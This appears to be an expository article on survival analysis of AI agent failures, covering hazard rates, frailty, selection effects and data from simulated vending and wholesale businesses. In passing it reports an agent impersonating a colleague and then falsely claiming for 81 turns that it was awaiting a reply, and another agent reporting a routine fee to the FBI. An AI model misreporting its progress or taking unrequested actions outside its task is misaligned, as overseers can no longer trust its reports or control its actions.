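# Run-to-run differences and selection effects in AI agent failure data

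## Failure rates of long-running agents and the question of selection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, choosing an action, such as sending an email or running code, and reading the result before choosing the next. Developers now set agents tasks that last for hours, or for months of simulated time, and they usually run the same agent several times because no two attempts go quite the same way. The pooled records of these attempts often show that agents that have already lasted a long time fail less often, per day or per step, than agents that have just started. Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), drew a similar conclusion from the task data of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

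The failure rate may fall over time for two different reasons. Agents may get better at a task as they go on, for instance by finding out which supplier delivers on time. Or no agent may improve, but the attempts that were fragile from the start break down early, leaving the sturdier ones. A developer who has only the combined record sees the same falling failure rate in both cases, although the reason to keep an old agent depends on whether it has learned something or had a good start.

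### What a run is

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task or simulation, ending when the agent fails, finishes or reaches a cut-off. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a long run in which the agent operates a vending machine business. The agent begins with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks up products with a search engine, orders them from wholesalers by email, and instructs a helper program that simulates the person who stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also choose to wait for the next morning. A formula calculates sales from the price, the weekday, the weather and some random noise. The work is not hard on any single day, but it is hard to keep up because the language model receives only the most recent part of its history at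 each step and has to rely on notes for everything older.

Newer simulations of this kind run longer. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to that benchmark, the agent runs the business for a full simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's page on it. In *MerchantBench*, the agent runs an online store for 365 simulated days.

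### When a run has failed

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Most of its methods come from medicine, where the event is often a death, which has a date. An agent's breakdown often has no such clear time, so whoever collects the data has to choose which event counts as the breakdown and use the same one for every run.

There are at least two ways to define when a vending machine run fails. One is the day the simulation ends the run early because the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. But by this definition, an agent that never bought or sold anything would count as healthy for more than eight months, because its $500 would cover the $2 daily fee for 250 days. The other is the day sales stop, which Backlund and Petersson also record and which is much closer to what a business owner would call failure.

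*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which the failure is harder to date. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged into "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 of the run's 98 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The failure could be dated to the renaming, to the misdirected message, or to the end of the run, when nothing had been done. The paper separates the *fault* (the candidate cause), the *error* (a wrong state of affairs that follows from it) and the *failure* (the point at which the agent violates what its task requires). A data set that mixes dates of all three kinds will record some early faults as late failures because they took a long time to come to light.

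The event can also be something other than a breakdown. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the step at which an agent first makes a claim, which ends its episode.

Failure rates can be measured per simulated day, message, tool call, token (a fragment of text that a language model processes) or hour of real time, and a rate may fall by one measure while staying level by another. If an agent's risk per message stays constant but it sends fewer and fewer messages each day, its risk per day falls only because it has become less active.

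### Survival curve, hazard and half-life

The table lists ten invented runs of a shop simulation, with failure times in simulated days. The simulation has a limit of 120 days, and the operator shut down run G on day 50 for server maintenance. The last three columns split each run's lifetime into the days it spent in each part of the simulation.

| Run | Last day | How it ended | Days lived, 1–30 | Days lived, 31–60 | Days lived, 61–120 |
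|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | failed | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | failed | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 13 | failed | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 22 | failed | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 28 | failed | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 41 | failed | 30 | 11 | 0 |
| G | 50 | stopped | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| H | 75 | failed | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| I | 120 | stopped | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| J | 120 | stopped | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total days** | | | 226 | 121 | 135 |
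| **Failures** | | | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The *survival curve* is the share of runs that have not yet failed, plotted against time. It starts at 100% and drops with each failure, so after run E fails it stands at 50%.

The *hazard* is the failure rate at a given moment among the runs that have not yet failed. It can be estimated by dividing the number of failures in a period by the total running time of all runs in that period. For the first thirty days this gives 5/226, or about 0.022 failures per run per day. For days 31 to 60 it gives 1/121, about 0.008, and for the rest 1/135, about 0.007. The hazard in this table falls to roughly a third of its starting value. Ten runs are too few to rule out luck, but this decline is the pattern that needs explaining.

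Runs G, I and J are *censored runs*, meaning they were stopped before they failed. Their true lifetimes are at least 50 days for G and 120 days for I and J. Counting run G as a failure would be wrong, and leaving it out would throw away 50 days without a failure. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains for cancer researchers. At each failure, the method multiplies the survival curve by the share of runs still under observation that got past it. When run F fails on day 41, five runs are left, so the curve drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4. Run G then leaves without moving the curve. When run H fails on day 75, three runs are left, so the curve drops to 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, and stays there.

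This works only if the censoring is *uninformative*, meaning that the stopped runs were as likely to fail later as the ones that continued. Server maintenance should meet this condition. An operator who stops runs that look hopeless violates it, and so can a cut-off set in a different unit from the one used to measure time to failure. Vending-Bench stops each run after 2,000 messages, so if time is measured in days, the day of censoring depends on how busy the agent was, and a busy agent may well have a different chance of failing than an idle one.

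The simplest case to compare any hazard with is a *constant hazard*, where the risk in the next moment is the same however long the run has lasted. If the hazard is λ per day, the survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−λt),

and the time in which half the runs fail is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. This is the *half-life*, as with radioactive atoms, and it applies from any starting point: of the runs alive on day 100, half will fail within one further half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, introduced the idea for AI agents, with time counted in the working time a human would need for the task. His example is that an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

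The whole table has 7 failures in 482 days, a rate of about 0.0145 per day. If that rate were constant, the half-life would be 48 days, and about 65% of runs would survive past day 30 and about 18% past day 120. The actual figures in the table are 50% and 27%. More runs fail early than a constant rate predicts, and more are still going at the end.

### Two ways to get a falling hazard

The numbers just computed are a *pooled hazard*, calculated from all runs together, whatever their differences. It was 0.022 a day in the first month and less than half of that afterwards, but it need not match the risk that each run faced, since a hazard is the event rate among the survivors at each time, and the make-up of that group changes. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) warn medical researchers about this in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*. The risk of one particular run as it goes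 on is its *within-run hazard*, which nobody ever observes, because a run fails at most once and a single date is not enough to work out a rate or how it changed.

If the within-run hazard really falls, the cause is a *change within a run*. An agent that has found a good supplier and written down a working routine has fewer ways left to go wrong. The hazard can also rise within a run, when old mistakes pile up in the agent's notes and new decisions build on them.

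In statistics, *frailty* is a persistent factor, not recorded in the data, that makes one run more likely to fail than another throughout. For example, the agent may have settled on a poor plan in the first hour, or the simulation may have assigned it a bad location. When runs differ in frailty, the frailer ones tend to fail and leave the pool first. The remaining runs are sturdier on average, so the pooled hazard falls even though no individual run's hazard has changed. This is the *selection effect*. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. This could happen without any of them gradually settling down, if there were two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate. The incorrigible would soon return to prison, and the rate among those still free would fall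 towards the rate of the reformed.

Two explanations fit the ten runs. Each run may have become safer after a difficult first month, or some runs may always have been at high risk and the rest always at low risk. An early failure is weak evidence that a run was fragile, because ten equally sturdy runs would also have a few early failures by chance. Labeling runs A to E as the fragile ones in hindsight therefore doesn't help decide between the explanations.

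Selection and change within runs can also occur together, and they can have opposite effects on the pooled hazard. Mixing runs with different hazards lowers the pooled hazard over time, so it may fall even while the hazard of every run is slowly rising. A level pooled hazard doesn't prove that hazards within runs are constant, either.

Whether a higher hazard counts as a change within a run or a lasting difference between runs can depend on when the records begin. Suppose an agent writes a false delivery date into its notes on day 3 and relies on it from then on. In records that begin on day 1, the run's hazard rises on day 3, which is a change within the run. In records that begin on day 10, the bad note is a lasting difference between this run and others, and it behaves exactly like frailty. Any attempt to tell the two apart therefore has to state when it starts counting.

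When an agent's pooled hazard falls over time, how much of the fall comes from fragile runs dropping out, and how much from individual runs becoming less likely to fail?

### Runs, tasks and models

The differences discussed so far are between runs of one agent on one task. Frailty can also differ between tasks and between the language models inside the agents. Some tasks have a higher failure rate per unit of time than others, whichever run attempts them, and some models fail more often than others on every task. A pool of several models, several tasks and several runs of each has differences at all three levels, and each can produce a selection effect.

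Ord (2025) notes that people's success rates on METR's tasks fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard implies. He points out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would by itself slow the decline. The AI curves avoid this problem because each covers a single model. But each still averages over many tasks, and if some tasks are easier per minute than others, selection among tasks will make the model's hazard look as if it falls.

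Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives each task its own frailty, which all runs of that task share. The frailty of a run, by contrast, disappears with the run. If an agent's runs are all equally sturdy within an easy task and within a hard one, the hazard pooled across both tasks still falls over time, because the runs that last are mostly runs of the easy task. On either task a fresh run is exactly as good as an old one, so the falling hazard does not show that long-lived runs are robust or that an operator should keep them going in preference to new ones. Conversely, large differences between runs of a single shop simulation do not show whether shop simulations are harder than coding tasks, and small differences between one model's runs do not show that another model's runs also differ little.

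The data differ between the levels too. In a shop simulation, researchers can follow a run day by day and record when it broke down. In a collection of tasks, each task has one fixed length, and the record usually includes only whether the agent succeeded, not when it failed. Estimating a hazard from such data requires assuming that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it cannot be tested with data of this kind.

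One should first ask what varied in the pool and what the person who assembled it held fixed. The degree of inequality between runs limits how far selection alone can lower a pooled hazard, so it helps to calculate that limit before looking at data. Measurements from long simulations can then show whether real runs are that unequal. A search for causes can show what makes some runs more robust, and once a cause is known, it is no longer hidden frailty and one can sort the runs by it. Statistical tests on existing success curves and repeated runs come next. If they don't settle the question, an experiment can compare old and new runs directly by copying or resuming runs from a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the agent and its environment. Decisions about whether to restart an agent, how far to extrapolate its record and how to rank it against others should wait until one of these steps settles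 the question at the level concerned.

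## Calculating what mixed runs do to the pooled failure rate

### Two kinds of run

Suppose a developer starts 1,000 runs of a shop simulation. Half are fragile and fail at a rate of 0.05 per simulated day, while the other half are robust and fail at 0.002 per day. Both rates stay constant because no run learns or wears out. The developer cannot tell which runs are fragile.

At the start the pooled hazard is the plain average of the two rates, 0.026. The fragile runs then disappear quickly. By the survival formula for a constant hazard, about 112 of the 500 fragile runs remain on day 30 (500 × e^(−1.5)), and about 471 of the 500 robust ones (500 × e^(−0.06)). Fragile runs now make up 19.2% of the survivors, and the pooled hazard is

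0.192 × 0.05 + 0.808 × 0.002 = 0.0112.

The table repeats the calculation for other days. Its last column gives the fragile runs' share of the failures that happen on that day.

| Day | Fragile runs left | Robust runs left | Fragile share of survivors | Pooled hazard | Fragile share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.0260 | 96% |
| 30 | 112 | 471 | 19% | 0.0112 | 86% |
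| 60 | 25 | 443 | 5% | 0.0046 | 58% |
| 100 | 3 | 409 | 0.8% | 0.0024 | 17% |

The pooled hazard falls to less than a tenth of its starting value in a hundred days, entirely because of selection. The last column shows that nearly all early failures come from fragile runs and most failures around day 100 come from robust ones. A comparison of early and late failure logs is therefore largely a comparison of two kinds of run, and may reveal little about how a run changes with age.

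If no run's hazard changes, the pooled hazard can never drop below that of the most robust runs, here 0.002. The size of the fall therefore depends on how unequal the runs are. If half the runs failed at 0.034 a day and half at 0.018, the pooled hazard would start at the same average of 0.026 but would fall only to 0.0207 by day 100. That is a fall of a fifth from a roughly twofold difference between runs, while the tenfold fall in the table came from a 25-fold difference.

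### The slope of the pooled hazard

The same arithmetic works for any number of kinds of run, and for hazards that change over time. Let h_i be the hazard of kind i at a given moment and w_i its share of the runs still going. The pooled hazard h is then the average hazard among the survivors:

h = Σ w_i h_i.

The next step is to find how fast h changes. Kind i loses runs at the rate h_i while the pool as a whole loses them at the rate h, so the share w_i changes at the rate −w_i(h_i − h). Kinds with an above-average hazard shrink as a share of the survivors, and the others grow. The slope of h, meaning its change per day, then has one part that comes from the changing hazards and one that comes from the changing shares:

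slope of h = Σ w_i × (slope of h_i) − Σ w_i (h_i − h) h_i.

The last sum is the variance of the hazards among the survivors, because deviations from an average cancel out and one may therefore replace the final h_i with (h_i − h). In words:

slope of the pooled hazard = average slope of the individual hazards − variance of the hazards among survivors.

*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) proves this for mortality and traces it to earlier work on how averages change, including a 1970 paper by George Price on natural selection. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (Lesniewski, 2026) derives the same formula for home loans. Borrowers who are quick to refinance leave a pool of mortgages first, so the rate of early repayment declines as the pool ages, even if no remaining borrower has become less willing to refinance.

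In the two-group example, every run's hazard starts 0.024 away from the average, so the variance is 0.024² = 0.000576. The pooled hazard therefore begins to fall by 0.000576 per day, even though no individual hazard changes. As the fragile runs fail, the variance drops to 0.000357 by day 30 and 0.00002 by day 100, when hardly any of them remain. The pooled curve flattens only because of this drop in variance.

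A variance is never negative, so selection can only push a pooled hazard down. If a pooled hazard rises by more than chance would explain, at least some runs must therefore be deteriorating. A falling pooled hazard does not show that any run is improving. In the example, every run's hazard could initially be rising by almost 0.000576 per day and the pooled hazard would still fall. For a robust run, that would be an increase of about 29% in a single day.

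If every run's hazard rises by the same amount, the same extra proportion of fragile and robust runs fails, so the mix of survivors on any given day still matches the table. To keep the pooled hazard at 0.026 for all hundred days, every run's hazard would have to rise by as much as selection lowers the pooled hazard, which is 0.0236 by day 100. A robust run that started at 0.002 would then have a hazard of 0.0256, nearly thirteen times its original value, while the developer's graph of the pooled hazard would stay flat.

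Vaupel and Missov also give an exact way to divide a change in the pooled hazard into a part that happened within runs and a part due to selection. The within-run part is the change in average hazard, between the two dates, of the runs still going at the later date. The selection part is the difference, at the earlier date, between those runs' average hazard and that of the whole pool. In the original example, the runs that reach day 100 already had an average hazard of 0.0024 on day 0, against 0.026 for the pool, so the entire fall of 0.0236 is due to selection. In the version with hidden deterioration, a rise of 0.0236 within runs cancels a fall of 0.0236 through selection.

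The split requires the day-0 hazard of the runs that reach day 100, which failure records don't contain. None of those runs failed before day 100, so a developer can't estimate this hazard by counting their failures. The developer has to rely on an assumption about the runs or on extra observations.

Selection can also give a pooled hazard a shape that is easily mistaken for a change in individual risk. Vaupel and Yashin take divorce as an example. Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall, and selection could produce this pattern even if no marriages went through a shaky period and recovered. Suppose that 95% of couples face a risk that grows steadily, by 0.002 for every unit of time, and that the other 5% never divorce. Vaupel and Yashin's formulas then give a pooled hazard that climbs to about 0.064 around time 44 and drops below 0.01 by time 75, even though the risk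 for a vulnerable couple has by then reached 0.15 and is still growing. The pooled hazard falls because most of the surviving marriages are those of immune couples.

They give a related example of a batch of machines in which some "lemons" break down at a high constant rate, while the rest are sound but slowly wear out. The pooled hazard falls while the lemons fail, then rises as the other machines wear out. Someone who watched the batch for a short time would see only the decline. A simulation limited to 120 days could likewise miss a later rise in failures among agents whose notes slowly fill with errors.

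### Air conditioners on Boeing 720s

This problem appeared with real equipment in the early 1960s, when Frank Proschan of Boeing studied the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airliners. According to RDocumentation's *aircond*, a page on a data set taken from the study, he recorded the service hours between one failure and the next. When he pooled the times from the whole fleet, the failure rate seemed to decline. The longer a system had run since its last breakdown, the less likely it seemed to break down in the next hour. That would be odd for machinery, which we expect to wear out.

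Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000) explains how pooling can produce a falling failure rate. Within each aircraft, the times between failures fitted a constant hazard, but the hazard differed from one aircraft to another. The long intervals in the pooled data came mostly from aircraft with low hazards, so the pooled failure rate was low at long intervals.

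Proschan explained the pooled data with a theorem that if each group's hazard falls or stays level, the mixture's hazard does too. This follows from the slope formula, because the average slope is then zero or negative and the variance can only lower it. He suggested that declining failure rates in other fields might also come from mixing groups.

It was harder to establish that the aircraft really differed, because one of two identical aircraft may break down more often by chance alone. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a post on a University of Surrey physics blog, explains the idea with two cooks who count the good Brussels sprouts between each bad one and want to know whether their shops differ or one of them was unlucky. The intended use was studying how crystals form in small droplets, which look alike even though one may contain an invisible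 speck of dirt that speeds up crystallisation.

Proschan could look at one aircraft and see that its hazard was constant, but someone with agent data usually can't do this for a single run. Mechanics repaired an air conditioner after each failure and returned it to service, so each aircraft supplied a series of failure times. An agent's run ends when it fails, so it supplies at most one. The nearest equivalent to an aircraft is something a developer can reuse, such as a task that many runs attempt or a checkpoint from which many copies can continue.

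### Frailty on a continuous scale

Assuming two groups keeps the arithmetic easy, but actual runs are unlikely to come in exactly two kinds. Demographers had the same problem with people, whose health varies by degrees. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for longevity. Their method represents all those differences with a single unobserved number, which they called frailty and which can take any value from zero upwards (Manton, Stallard and Vaupel, 1986).

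Because of selection, the death rate of a generation rises more slowly than the risk of any person in it. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard life tables therefore underestimate how quickly individuals age and overestimate current life expectancy. Their calculations with Swedish mortality data suggested that these errors might be important, especially in old age. By the same reasoning, individual agent runs may be deteriorating faster than their pooled hazard suggests.

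The calculation needs an assumption about how frailty varies across the population. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities. Let each run's hazard be constant and equal to the mean rate r multiplied by the run's frailty, and let frailty have an average of 1 and a variance of v across all runs at the start. If frailty follows a gamma distribution, then

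pooled hazard at time t = r/(1 + v·r·t).

This result follows from the slope formula. When each run's hazard is constant, the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among surviving runs. Under gamma frailty, that variance divided by the square of the survivors' average hazard is always v, so the pooled hazard h falls at the rate v·h². Its inverse, 1/h, therefore grows by v each day from a starting value of 1/r. A developer who suspects this kind of selection can plot 1/h against time and look for a straight line with slope v.

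The parameter v measures how unequal the runs are. If v is 0, all runs are alike and the pooled hazard stays at r. If v is small, frailty follows a bell-shaped curve around the average. At v = 1 the distribution is exponential, with many runs well below the average risk and a few far above it. At higher values, more of the runs have a risk near zero. The next table uses the same starting rate as the two-group example, r = 0.026, and changes only v.

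| Frailty variance v | Pooled hazard, day 30 | Pooled hazard, day 100 | Days until the hazard halves | Runs left on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0260 | 0.0260 | never | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0187 | 0.0113 | 77 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.0146 | 0.0072 | 38 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.0102 | 0.0042 | 19 | 40% |

The average risk on day 0 is the same in every row, but a larger v concentrates more of it in a minority of very fragile runs. The pooled hazard therefore falls sooner and further, and more runs survive. The hazard reaches half its day 0 value at time 1/(v·r).

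With gamma frailty, the pooled hazard is r × S^v when a share S of the runs is still going, so it can be calculated without knowing the elapsed time. When half the runs have failed, the hazard has halved if v is 1 and dropped to a quarter if v is 2. The formula also shows how unequal the runs would have to be for selection to explain an observed fall. If the hazard drops to a tenth of its starting value while half the runs are still going, v would have to be about 3.3.

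The ten invented runs of the previous section can serve as an example. About 50% of them lasted beyond day 30, and about 27% beyond day 120. The gamma curve through those two points has r ≈ 0.047 and v ≈ 1.8, so selection alone could explain the falling pooled failure rate if the standard deviation of the runs' hazards were about 1.35 times their mean. We would need measurements other than the survival curve to judge whether that much variation is plausible for runs of one agent on one simulation, because a pool of identical runs whose hazards all fell as 0.047/(1 + 0.085t) would have exactly the same curve. Zhao examines this ambiguity in time-horizon data.

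Gamma frailty is popular mainly because it is easy to work with. *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, another 1985 paper by Vaupel and Yashin, says that several researchers in different fields discovered this independently. But the frailty of AI runs may not follow a gamma distribution, and the shape of the distribution affects the pooled hazard. In the two-group example, v is 0.000576/0.026², or 0.85. A gamma distribution with the same mean and v starts at the same hazard with the same slope, but it gives 0.0156 on day 30 and 0.0081 on day 100, where the two groups gave 0.0112 and 0.0024. After about day 540, the gamma hazard is the lower of the two. The two-group hazard cannot drop below 0.002, whereas the gamma distribution always includes some runs with even lower hazards, so its pooled hazard keeps falling towards zero.

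*The Deviant Dynamics* compares the gamma curve with other frailty distributions, including the lognormal, in which the logarithm of frailty follows a bell curve. When only 5% of the population survives and v = 0.1, the hazard of a run of average frailty is 1.35 times the pooled hazard for gamma frailty and 1.30 times for lognormal, so the shape makes little difference. With v = 2, the factor is 400 for gamma and only about 8 for lognormal. The gap is much smaller at the same v when half the population survives, with factors of 4 and 2.2. Estimates of how much selection has lowered a hazard are therefore much more reliable while many runs are still going than near the end, when few remain and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape. Comparisons between agents need the same caution, because selection alone can make their pooled hazards converge or even cross.

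### The spread of failure times

Mixing runs also spreads out their failure times. The standard deviation of the failure times divided by their mean measures this spread without requiring an estimate of the hazard at each moment. If all runs share one constant hazard λ, the mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ, so the ratio is 1 for any λ.

In the two-group example, the fragile runs last 20 days on average and the robust ones 500, so the overall mean is 260 days. The scatter of failure times around each group's own mean contributes the average of 20² and 500², or 125,200, to the variance. The difference between the group means adds 240², or 57,600. The total variance is 182,800, so the standard deviation is about 428 days, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 428/260 = 1.64.

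For any mixture of constant hazards, the square of the ratio equals 1 plus twice the relative variance of the runs' expected lifetimes (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The ratio is therefore at least 1, and it grows as the runs' expected lifetimes become more unequal.

Vaupel and Yashin found the same widening in human life spans. They calculated that in a population with a frailty variance of 1, three quarters of people are alive at age 62.6 and 1% at 95.2, a range of almost 33 years. A person of average frailty has a 75% chance of being alive at 61.1 and a 1% chance at 83.6, a range of 22.5 years. The difference between this person and the whole population is greatest among the very old.

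A ratio above 1 shows that the runs do not share a constant hazard, but it does not show why. The Weibull distribution, a standard model in reliability engineering, has a shape parameter k. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Identical runs with k at about 0.63 would also have a ratio of 1.64. Each run's hazard would fall as it went on, and no run would have started out more fragile than another.

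A ratio near 1 is also ambiguous, because differences between runs (frailty) raise the ratio while a rising hazard within runs lowers it, and the two effects can cancel. A ratio clearly below 1 is more informative. No mixture of constant hazards can produce it, so the hazard must rise within at least some runs.

The ratio also requires complete lifetimes, which long simulations rarely provide. If the two-group simulation stopped after 365 days, nearly half of the robust runs would still be going. Recording day 365 as their failure date would lower the ratio from 1.64 to 1.08, making a very unequal pool look almost uniform. Leaving those runs out would give 1.35, which is also too low. With censored runs, it is better to calculate the spread from a fitted survival curve, although the result depends on how the curve continues beyond the cut-off. For gamma frailty with v of 0.5 or more, the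 theoretical standard deviation is infinite, and the ratio from a finite set of runs mostly reflects how long the few longest ones lasted.

With few runs, the ratio can also differ noticeably from 1 by chance. If n runs share one constant hazard, the calculated ratio scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred runs and about 0.3 for ten. A ratio of 1.64 from a hundred complete runs would be strong evidence against a constant shared rate, but a ratio of 1.3 from ten runs could easily be chance.

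## Measuring how far runs of the same agent differ

Selection can cause a large fall in a pooled hazard only if runs differ a lot from the start. For selection to explain the fall in the ten invented runs, the standard deviation of the runs' hazards would have to be about 1.35 times their mean. Simulated businesses are a good source of real figures because several research groups have run the same agent in them repeatedly and published the results.

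### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher starts several models in several simulated worlds, several times each, and records one number per run, such as the final bank balance. A common way to describe that number is

result = overall average + model effect + world effect + model-world effect + run effect.

The model effect is how much better or worse one model does than the others on average. The world effect covers conditions that help or hurt every model, such as strong demand. The model-world effect covers worlds that suit one model better than another, and the run effect is whatever still differs when the same model attempts the same world again. If these effects are independent of each other, their variances add up:

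total variance = σ²(model) + σ²(world) + σ²(model-world) + σ²(run).

A *world seed* is the number that fixes the random events in a simulated environment, so that several runs can face the same world. If every run uses the same seed, the spread between a model's runs reflects only the run variance, but the researcher can't tell whether the model is good in general or just suits that world. If every run uses a different seed, that spread combines the world, model-world and run variances. To separate a model's run variance from the combined effect of the other two, the researcher needs at least two worlds and at least two runs in each.

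Suppose an agent earns 10 and 14 in world A, and 20 and 24 in world B. The variance within each world is 8, which estimates the run variance. The two world averages, 12 and 22, have a variance of 50. Each average of two runs still contains half of the run variance, so subtracting 4 leaves 46 as the estimated variance between worlds. That is about 85% of the total variance of 54. This matters to an operator because restarting an agent produces a new run but usually leaves the suppliers and customers as they were.

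Even runs with identical constant hazards fail at very different times. In the invented pool of fragile and robust runs, the 25-fold difference between the two kinds accounted for only 32% of the variance in failure times, and chance accounted for the rest. A wide spread between runs is therefore weak evidence that they differ in frailty until the spread expected from chance alone is subtracted.

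### Five attempts at a vending machine

The oldest of these simulations is Vending-Bench, from February 2025. Backlund and Petersson tested nine language models in five runs each and had one person run the same business for five hours. A model's run usually took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. The main score was final net worth, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Today's models are far stronger, but the paper is still useful because it describes individual runs in detail.

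Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth, $2,217.93. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476, the starting $500 less $24 in fees. Net worth grew in three of its five runs, so those three must have averaged at least $3,370. In the best run, the agent tracked its stock and daily sales throughout and worked out that sales rose at weekends. In the shortest, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, could not stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

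Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made a small profit on average, with a mean net worth of $571.85, but only one of its five runs succeeded. The other four failed within a few days without selling anything. Since the mean was 89 units sold per run, the successful run sold about 445. The failed runs ended with between $476 and $500, so the successful one must have ended with roughly $860 to $955. Two of GPT-4o mini's runs made money and three failed early.

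In rare cases, a run recovered from a breakdown. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. At message 1,081 it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then sent the helper program to try again and made some sales. This run failed early if failure means the day the agent gives up, but much later if it means the last sale. Standard survival methods assume that a failed run never returns, so anyone with such data needs a rule for runs that do.

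Backlund and Petersson also give the average number of days until sales stopped: 102 for Sonnet, 86 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 15 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are the paper's closest measure of lifetimes, but they seem to mix failures with cut-offs. The human sold for 67 days, which was 100% of the run, so that run is censored because sales were still going when the session ended. Sonnet's best run kept to its routine until the message limit, so it was probably censored too, in which case Sonnet's true average is longer than 102 days.

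The paper also gives a small example of how a changing pool of runs can create a trend. Average tool use by Sonnet and o3-mini declines over the days, which could look like agents gradually becoming idle. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline to fewer runs still going, although o3-mini did have long periods with little activity around the time its net worth fell, near day 150. The message limit may add to the effect, because busy runs reach it on an earlier day, leaving mostly quiet runs in the late part of the graph.

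The same paper also compares the average day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the average day on which its sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, and the paper concludes that growing input length could not be the only reason for the breakdowns. But these are averages for nine models, so they can't show whether the runs of one model fail sooner when their memory fills sooner. The low correlation also depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days to fill its memory, much longer than any other, and stopped selling on day 25. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. The paper lists identical mean and worst results for Gemini 2.0 Pro, so its numbers may come from only one run.

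Even a correlation of 0.81 would not mean that full memory causes failure. The day memory fills and the day the agent fails are both counted in simulated days, so a model that sends many messages per day will reach both sooner. Better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's conclusion is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

*Vending-Bench 2* avoids unequal run lengths because every model is supposed to operate the business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the score is the average year-end balance over five runs. Andon Labs, which developed both versions, estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000. The average is convenient for ranking models but not enough for studying frailty, because a model that ends all five runs with $5,000 gets the same score as one that ends one run with $25,000 and the other four with nothing.

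### Repeated runs in one world

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete figures on how runs differ. In its simulation, an agent starts with $80,000 and runs an international wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. Each of 15 models ran ten times, with the same world seed for all 150 runs. The table shows the results, with the standard deviation also given as a fraction of the mean.

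| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Runs that kept the starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 0.35 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 0.28 | 10 of 10 |
| Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 0.21 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | 0.22 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 0.16 | 10 of 10 |
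| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 0.38 | 8 of 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 0.39 | 4 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | 0.34 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 0.57 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | $30,921 | 0.55 | 1 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | 0.52 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $31,145 | 0.65 | 0 of 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $35,218 | 0.82 | 1 of 10 |
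| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 1.13 | 1 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 1.34 | 0 of 10 |

The same variance calculation works with models in place of worlds. With results in thousands of dollars, the average variance within a model is about 1,506, a standard deviation of $38,800. The variance of the 15 model means is about 2,676. A mean of ten runs still contains a tenth of the run variance, so subtracting 151 leaves 2,525 for the variance between models. Differences between models therefore account for 2,525/(2,525 + 1,506), or 62.6%, of the variance of a single result, and differences between runs of the same model account for the other 37.4%.

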